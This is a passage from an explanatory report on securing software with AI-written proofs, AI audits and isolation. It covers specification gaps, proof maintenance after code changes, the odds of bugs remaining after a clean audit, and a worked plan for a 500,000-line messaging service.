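A correct specification helped considerably, but one the model wrote itself did not. Also requiring a valid proof against the model's own specification lowered the average by only 0.1 percentage points, so the model had little trouble with the proofs. A valid proof against a specification the model wrote is therefore weak evidence that the fix is right.

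When the model had to write a specification from the issue alone, AI auditors accepted only 56% of the specifications, and 42.5% left out part of the required behaviour. For example, an issue might require changes to one function that saves settings and another that loads them. If the specification covers only saving, the proof can succeed while loading remains broken.

The hidden tests missed mistakes too. An AI auditor looked for inputs on which the model's fix behaved differently from the human one. It found such inputs for nearly a third of the passing fixes written without a specification, and counting those fixes as failures lowered the score from 85.0% to 58.2%. Some of them may still be acceptable, because the human fix isn't necessarily the only correct one.

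Developers probably can't expect the 95.1% in practice, because the agents that wrote the correct specifications had seen the human fix, which doesn't exist yet when someone reports a new bug. The proofs also cover translations of the fixes, and AI judges decided whether each translation matched the Python code.

### What one changed line affects

An example from Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, shows how far a small change can reach. The function clamp moves a number x into the range from lo to hi. Suppose a developer replaces

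max(lo, min(hi, x))

with

min(hi, max(lo, x))

The two versions return the same result whenever lo is at most hi. But for lo = 5, hi = 0 and x = 7, the old version returns 5 and the new one returns 0.

The example has five theorems about clamp and about score, a function that uses clamp to keep a number between 0 and 100. All five proofs still pass after the change, but ProofPatch, a tool that records people's reviews of theorems, marks every review of all five as needing to be repeated. Two of the theorems don't mention clamp, so a reviewer who looked only for changes in their text would miss them.

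At least one of the earlier decisions no longer stands, although Che and colleagues write that they all do. A reviewer had rejected the theorem that the result is never below lo, because it unnecessarily assumed that lo is no greater than hi. With the new version, the theorem needs this assumption, because without it the result can be 0 when lo is 5.

The change can also introduce a bug that an audit of the changed line alone could easily miss. Suppose a packet parser calls clamp(0, length − 1, x) to decide which byte to read, and its buffer always contains at least one byte of padding. For an empty packet, hi is −1. The old version of clamp returned 0, so the parser read harmless padding. The new version returns −1, so the parser reads memory before the start of the buffer.

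| Earlier result | What to do after the change |
|---|---|
| Proofs about clamp and score | Run them again; they pass |
| Reviews of those theorems | Repeat them; at least one decision changes |
| Review of an unrelated theorem | Keep it |
| Audit of clamp | Repeat it |
| Audit of the packet parser | Repeat it, because the parser calls clamp |
| Audit of code that clamp can't affect | Keep it until the next full audit |

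Repeating the reviews need not be much work. Che and colleagues simulated reviews for 229 pairs of successive versions of files in Lean's mathematics library, and ProofPatch marked 118 of the 12,898 reviews, or less than 1%, to be repeated. Comparing the text of the theorems would have missed 78 of these. Definitions may change more often in ordinary software than in a mathematics library. Upgrading Lean itself takes more work, because ProofPatch then marks every review to be repeated.

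### A routine for every change

Developers should run the proofs automatically on every code change, using a fixed version of the prover. If they upgrade the prover separately, they know that any new failure comes from the upgrade. An agent can then try to repair the proof, though some repairs don't need a model. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) reports that simple, predefined edits, such as unfolding a definition, often repaired proofs that had failed after developers restructured the code. It tested these edits only on failures that suited them.

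A person should approve any change to a specification or assumption, or to a definition that either uses. For a bug fix, the reviewer should also compare the new specification with the whole bug report, because the most common mistake in SWE-Proof was leaving something out.

The next step is to repeat the audit on the changed functions, their callers and any other code that uses the same data. Checking the callers alone would miss bugs like the one in ksmbd, where one connection freed a record that another was still using. At FM-Agent's rate, auditing 500 affected lines would take about 6 million tokens, or 1/2,000 of what a million-line codebase would need. A project could therefore audit every change but might repeat the full audit only a few times a year, or when a much better model appears. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly AI audits go out of date, so each project has to judge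 how often to repeat the full audit.

Every confirmed bug should lead to a new test and a new instruction for future audits. For the packet parser, the test would send an empty packet and fail if the parser read outside the buffer. The instruction could be to find every call to clamp whose upper limit might be below its lower limit, which may reveal the same mistake elsewhere. If the code has proofs, developers can also make lo <= hi a precondition of clamp. The parser's proof will then fail until someone handles empty packets separately.

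## Dividing a large codebase between proof, audit and isolation

Proofs and audits both take a lot of work to keep up to date, but neither is enough alone for a codebase with hundreds of thousands of lines. AI audits miss too many bugs to replace proofs, and proving all the code would take too much work. Developers therefore have to choose which parts to prove, which to audit, and which to isolate so that their bugs can do little harm.

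### Whether audits can replace proofs

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for proof because an attacker needs only one good bug, while defenders have to find them all. Faster patching won't protect defenders if attackers have similar models, but no model can find an input that breaks a rule the code provably keeps. Galois, whose business is formal methods, calls proof "the last patch you need", which is true only until the code changes. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) extends the argument to new software and would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

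*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* argues for testing very large systems by running them, because execution takes far fewer resources than proof, and having agents reason through a million lines would also take too many. Its main example is CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore. When CODE-AUGUR's agent judges code safe, it must write its reason into the code as an assertion. A fuzzer then searches for an input that violates the assertion, and inputs that come close count as progress.

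An assertion helped reveal a bug in Little CMS, a colour-management library. One function checks that an image's pixel format fits its colour profile, but a wildcard setting skips the check. An attacker can then declare 13 colour channels where the library expects one, which makes a later function in a different file read past the end of a buffer. An agent reading the code sees a sensible check. An ordinary fuzzer gets no signal when the channel counts first differ, but an assertion that they must be equal provides one.

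CODE-AUGUR found between 34% and 370% more bugs than leading AI agents on two benchmarks. But most of its assertions are simple local rules, and together they don't provide a guarantee about the whole system. The essay concedes this limit. An academic wrote it, so any vested interest is in a line of research rather than in sales.

Chaliasos regards tests, AI audits, human audits and proofs as layers that are "not substitutes for one another", and advises against demanding a proof of an entire codebase. This view suits Chaliasos's company, which sells several of the layers. But Chaliasos also admits, against the company's interest, that its AI auditor missed bugs that people found later.

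Much of the disagreement depends on how many bugs audits miss. In Anthropic's test with 21 known logic bugs, the best model found 15 from the code alone, and Mythos 5 found 20 or 21 when it was also given the rule that the code broke. Galois can cite the first result, but the second suggests that audits with well-written rules could come much closer to a proof. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) gives more evidence that reviews leave serious bugs. It describes five attack chains against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, all of which experts had examined for years.

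The amount of proof needed per line of code varies so widely that the figures can support arguments for or against proof. Ho and colleagues report that the SymCrypt team's entire Lean development, including its libraries, has 237,000 lines for 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 lines per line of code. The xv6 kernel proof in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* has 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of code, or about 240 lines per line of code. Audits are much cheaper. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, FM-Agent, which checks one function at a time, would cost about six cents a line, compared with a few dollars a line for SymCrypt's proofs.

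The speed of attackers matters because a bug does no harm until somebody exploits it. If ten serious bugs remain after an audit and each has a 1% chance per year of being exploited, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one attack rises to about 65%. Chaliasos cites counts by the blockchain security company PeckShield, which recorded 16 cryptocurrency hacks in January 2026 and 50 in August. But losses in August were about half those in July, and the counts don't show how many attackers used AI.

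On this evidence, an audit can't replace a proof where one remaining bug would be fatal and somebody can state exactly the rule the code must follow. Most code doesn't meet both conditions, and for that code an audit is often the only realistic option. Proofs can't replace audits either, because a proof compares code only with its specification. A commenter on LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers, points out that a language model can also notice when code does something nobody would plausibly have wanted.

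### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose 50 of 100 similar programs contain a serious bug. An audit with 80% recall finds the bug in 40 programs and reports nothing for the other 60. Ten of those 60 still have a bug, so a program that passes has a 17% chance of containing one. An audit with 30% recall finds the bug in only 15 programs and passes the other 85, of which 35, or 41%, are faulty.

In general, if p is the chance of a serious bug before the audit and r is the recall, a clean audit leaves a chance of

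p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

This assumes that the audit raises no false alarms about sound programs. For p = 50%, the results are:

| Recall | Where the figure comes from | Chance of a bug after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Illustration | 41% |
| 52% | Mythos 5, code only | 32% |
| 71% | Mythos 5.2, code only | 22% |
| 80% | Illustration | 17% |
| 95% | Mythos 5, given the broken rule | 5% |

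The 71% chance may be too high for new bugs. It would fall to 31% at the 56% recall Mythos 5.2 had on bugs that no model recognised. Recall may be lower still on private software. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, models perform best on code that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects, and are probably weakest on specialised systems such as banking software.

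The chance that the program had a serious bug before the audit matters as much as the audit's recall. If that chance is 90%, which is more realistic for a large program, an audit with 80% recall that finds nothing lowers it only to 64%.

An attacker may also use a different model from the defender's. The security company Echo had three models examine the same three libraries, and only one of the 121 potential issues was flagged by all three, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. On one library, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, found six automatically validated issues that Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Each model ran only once, so more runs would probably have increased the overlap. Even so, a clean report from one model is weak evidence that another would find nothing.

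A proof reduces the risk from the bugs it covers. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on where to spend money on verification, attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors. At that rate, a program with a 50% chance of a serious bug has a 35% chance of a memory error and a 15% chance of another kind of bug. Suppose developers prove that the program has no memory errors, and that a mistake in the trusted base would let a faulty program pass 1% of the time. The chance of a serious bug falls from 50% to 23%, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from other kinds of bug.

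By this measure, a successful proof of memory safety is worth slightly less than a clean audit with 80% recall. Together they leave about 6%, or 13% if the audit's recall is only 50%. Each covers some of what the other misses, so a team with a fixed budget should usually not try to perfect either one.

The 1% is an illustration and would be far too optimistic for an unreviewed proof. At 20%, the proof would leave a 31% chance of a serious bug. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a benchmark in which models described real systems in TLA+, a language for specifying designs. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus therefore recommend translating code mechanically; their company, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work. Bugs in the proof checker, such as those found in Lean's in 2026, are a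 smaller risk.

### Isolation: shrinking the code that must be trusted

Isolation means arranging a system so that a fault in one component can't spread to the others. It doesn't require anyone to find the fault or to specify what the component should do, so it's especially useful for large amounts of ordinary code.

A memory-safe language isolates the parts of a single program from one another. In safe Rust, the compiler rejects code that could read or overwrite memory it has no right to use. This also makes proofs shorter. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains that the company doesn't prove memory safety for such code, because Rust already guarantees it. The guarantee doesn't cover blocks of code that programmers mark as unsafe. It also depends on the compiler, which is therefore part of the trusted base, and Anthropic's model found several dozen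 type-safety problems in the Rust compiler.

A sandbox isolates a whole process by limiting which files, devices and network connections it can use. The operating system enforces those limits, so an attacker who controls the process may still escape through a bug in the operating system's kernel. Using a smaller kernel or a virtual machine leaves less code where such a bug could occur.

Amazon's Firecracker shows how large the reduction can be. Amazon's cloud services run customers' programs inside virtual machines, each with its own operating system, which the customer's code might take over. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, Linux has about 40 million lines, Firecracker has 50,000, and KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, has 150,000. An attacker who controls one virtual machine, including its entire Linux kernel, still has to get through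 Firecracker or KVM to reach another customer. Together these have 200,000 lines, 0.5% as many as Linux. The true figure is somewhat higher, because KVM runs inside the host computer's own Linux kernel, and an attacker may be able to reach other parts of that kernel.

A verified kernel such as seL4 could reduce the trusted code further, but a busy server needs seL4's multicore version, which nobody had verified when the essay appeared.

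Isolation forces an attacker to find more than one bug. If an attacker has a 60% chance of finding a usable bug in a parser and a 20% chance of escaping its sandbox, the chance of doing both is 12%, provided the two are independent. But Anthropic's attacks on Chrome and Safari, both of which use sandboxes, show that a capable model can combine several steps.

The boundary also needs rules about what may cross it. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) describes how KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, lost $292 million after somebody compromised an outside verifier, which then signed a forged message. The code worked as written, but one component trusted another too much. The company argues that audits miss such assumptions because people rarely write them down, and that formal specifications expose them. A list of what each component may request from the others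 would also expose many of these assumptions.

### A messaging service with 500,000 lines

Suppose a company runs an encrypted messaging service with 500,000 lines of code. Of these, 8,000 lines create, store and use the keys, 42,000 parse images, videos and other files that strangers can send, and 450,000 do everything else. A reasonable division would be:

| Part | Method | Property | Evidence that the work is complete |
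|---|---|---|---|
| Key handling, 8,000 lines | Audit, then proof | Keys never leave the process, and messages reach the network only in encrypted form, for devices the user has approved | A clean rebuild passes two checkers, planted bugs make the proof fail, and the release uses exactly the proved version |
| Parsers, 42,000 lines | Sandbox, then no-crash proofs | No file makes a parser crash or use memory it doesn't own | Every format has a proved entry point, and a hostile program put in the parser's place can't open files or connections |
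| Everything else, 450,000 lines | Isolation and repeated AI audits | A written list of rules, such as "the server never sends a message to someone outside the conversation" | Agents find at least 80% of planted bugs, and a model from another company finds nothing new |

The company should start with isolation, because moving code between processes later would invalidate proofs about it. It can put the keys in one process and each parser in its own. An attacker who takes over a parser that receives one file and returns only pixels will find little to steal, since they already know what is in the file. Isolation provides this protection even before anyone has found a bug.

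Next, the company should audit the key handling and the messages between the processes, then the parsers and the rest. Auditing the key handling before the proof begins keeps agents from spending time trying to prove false theorems. At FM-Agent's rate, the 450,000 lines would take about 5.4 billion tokens.

The proof of the key handling can then begin. It would take about 110,000 lines of Lean at the SymCrypt team's ratio, or about 1.9 million lines of Rocq at xv6's. AI agents have produced more lines than either estimate. The slow part is getting experts to agree on the specification, which would have about 1,400 lines at SymCrypt's ratio. If the company uses the Signal protocol, it could borrow from the published specifications for Signal. It also needs a separate check for timing leaks.

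The parsers come last because their sandboxes already limit the damage. The company should begin with formats that the app opens without any action by the user, such as preview images. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the effort involved. Agents proved 22 theorems about parts of liblzma, a widely used decompression library, while people kept control of the specifications. The theorems establish that the code is memory-safe and that its results are correct if it finishes, as long as callers meet the preconditions and outside functions behave as assumed. The work also exposed a case in which the C standard leaves the library's behaviour undefined. But the function lzma_decode alone took 1,595 agent sessions. If a parser would be this hard to prove, rewriting it in Rust may take less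 work.

The other 450,000 lines include menus, notifications, search and billing, where "correct" is often hard to define. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which no mathematical formula exists. Individual rules can still be precise, so the company can write assertions for them, as CODE-AUGUR does, and prove a few of the most important ones.

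Serious bugs will almost certainly remain in this part. If it starts with one for every 10,000 lines, or 45 in total, an audit that finds 80% of them leaves nine, and one that finds 30% leaves about 31. If bugs occur independently and an average of nine remain, the chance that none remains is e^(−9), or about 1 in 8,000.

The company should therefore ask how much of this code can read users' messages. The code that displays, stores and searches messages has to read them unencrypted, however well the proof protects the keys. If that code is 60,000 lines long, it starts with about six serious bugs. An audit with 80% recall leaves 1.2 of them on average, and a 70% chance that at least one remains. Raising the recall to 95% would lower this chance to 26%. Redesigning the app to isolate the messages, so that only 10,000 lines can read them, would lower it further, to 18%, even at 80% recall.

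Some risk remains in every part. The specification for the key handling may omit something, and its proof may rely on a false assumption about the phone. A compromised parser may escape its sandbox. A bug in the display code may expose messages even if that code has no direct network access, because it could use the key-handling process to send them to an attacker who is an approved contact. Anyone who can sign an update can replace the whole app, so the signing key and the update check need the same care as the message keys.

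### Where to invest in verification

A company can choose how to divide its codebase, but much of its code comes from libraries that thousands of other companies also use. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* compares two ways for outside funders to help. They could pay to verify widely used codebases with fewer than 200,000 lines, or they could fund better AI tools that might make it possible to verify projects with more than a million.

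The essay assumes that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the code's size. Studies of earlier projects suggest that specifications grow in proportion to code, and that proofs grow with the square of the specification. If a project with L lines took P person-years, one with n lines would take

P × (n/L)²

The essay extrapolates from seL4, which took 20 person-years for 10,000 lines. On that basis, a codebase of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, or 200 if AI made the work ten times as fast. The essay's upper limit for a major project is 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort behind Linux. Within that limit, by its estimate, about 100,000 lines are feasible without AI, 500,000 with a tenfold speed-up and a million with a hundredfold one. The essay treats million-line projects as a gamble because it forecast a speed-up of only three to ten times over the next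 few years.

The essay appeared before the large machine-checked proofs of autumn 2026, so its forecast now looks cautious. Its formula also treats a codebase as one interdependent program. If developers can divide n lines into k independent components of equal size, the total effort falls by a factor of k. By this formula, 500,000 lines would take 50,000 person-years as one program but 1,000 as 50 separate components. Real components are never fully independent, but isolation can reduce the effort of proof as well as limit damage. Anthropic and Theorem's no-crash proofs similarly used a separate theorem for each entry point. Proving simple properties of many separate components will therefore probably become feasible well before proving the full correctness of a single million-line program.

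Metz reports for The New York Times that Anthropic, OpenAI and the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence hope to verify the world's software with Lean. Somebody still has to specify how each application should behave, and designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use it. According to UA.News, Google DeepMind said after its work on Signal that extending the method to large amounts of code needs further development.

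The smaller bet has a different weakness, which is that people may not use the verified code. miTLS, a verified library for secure web connections, took ten years to develop, yet far more people use OpenSSL. Funders should therefore agree on an adoption plan with the maintainers before work begins. The essay's candidates are zlib, SQLite, the download library libcurl, Firecracker and KVM.

Firecracker and KVM look like the best choices for formal proof, because a proof that no virtual machine can break out would also limit the damage from bugs in the software running inside. That software includes Linux kernels of 40 million lines, which nobody is likely to verify soon.
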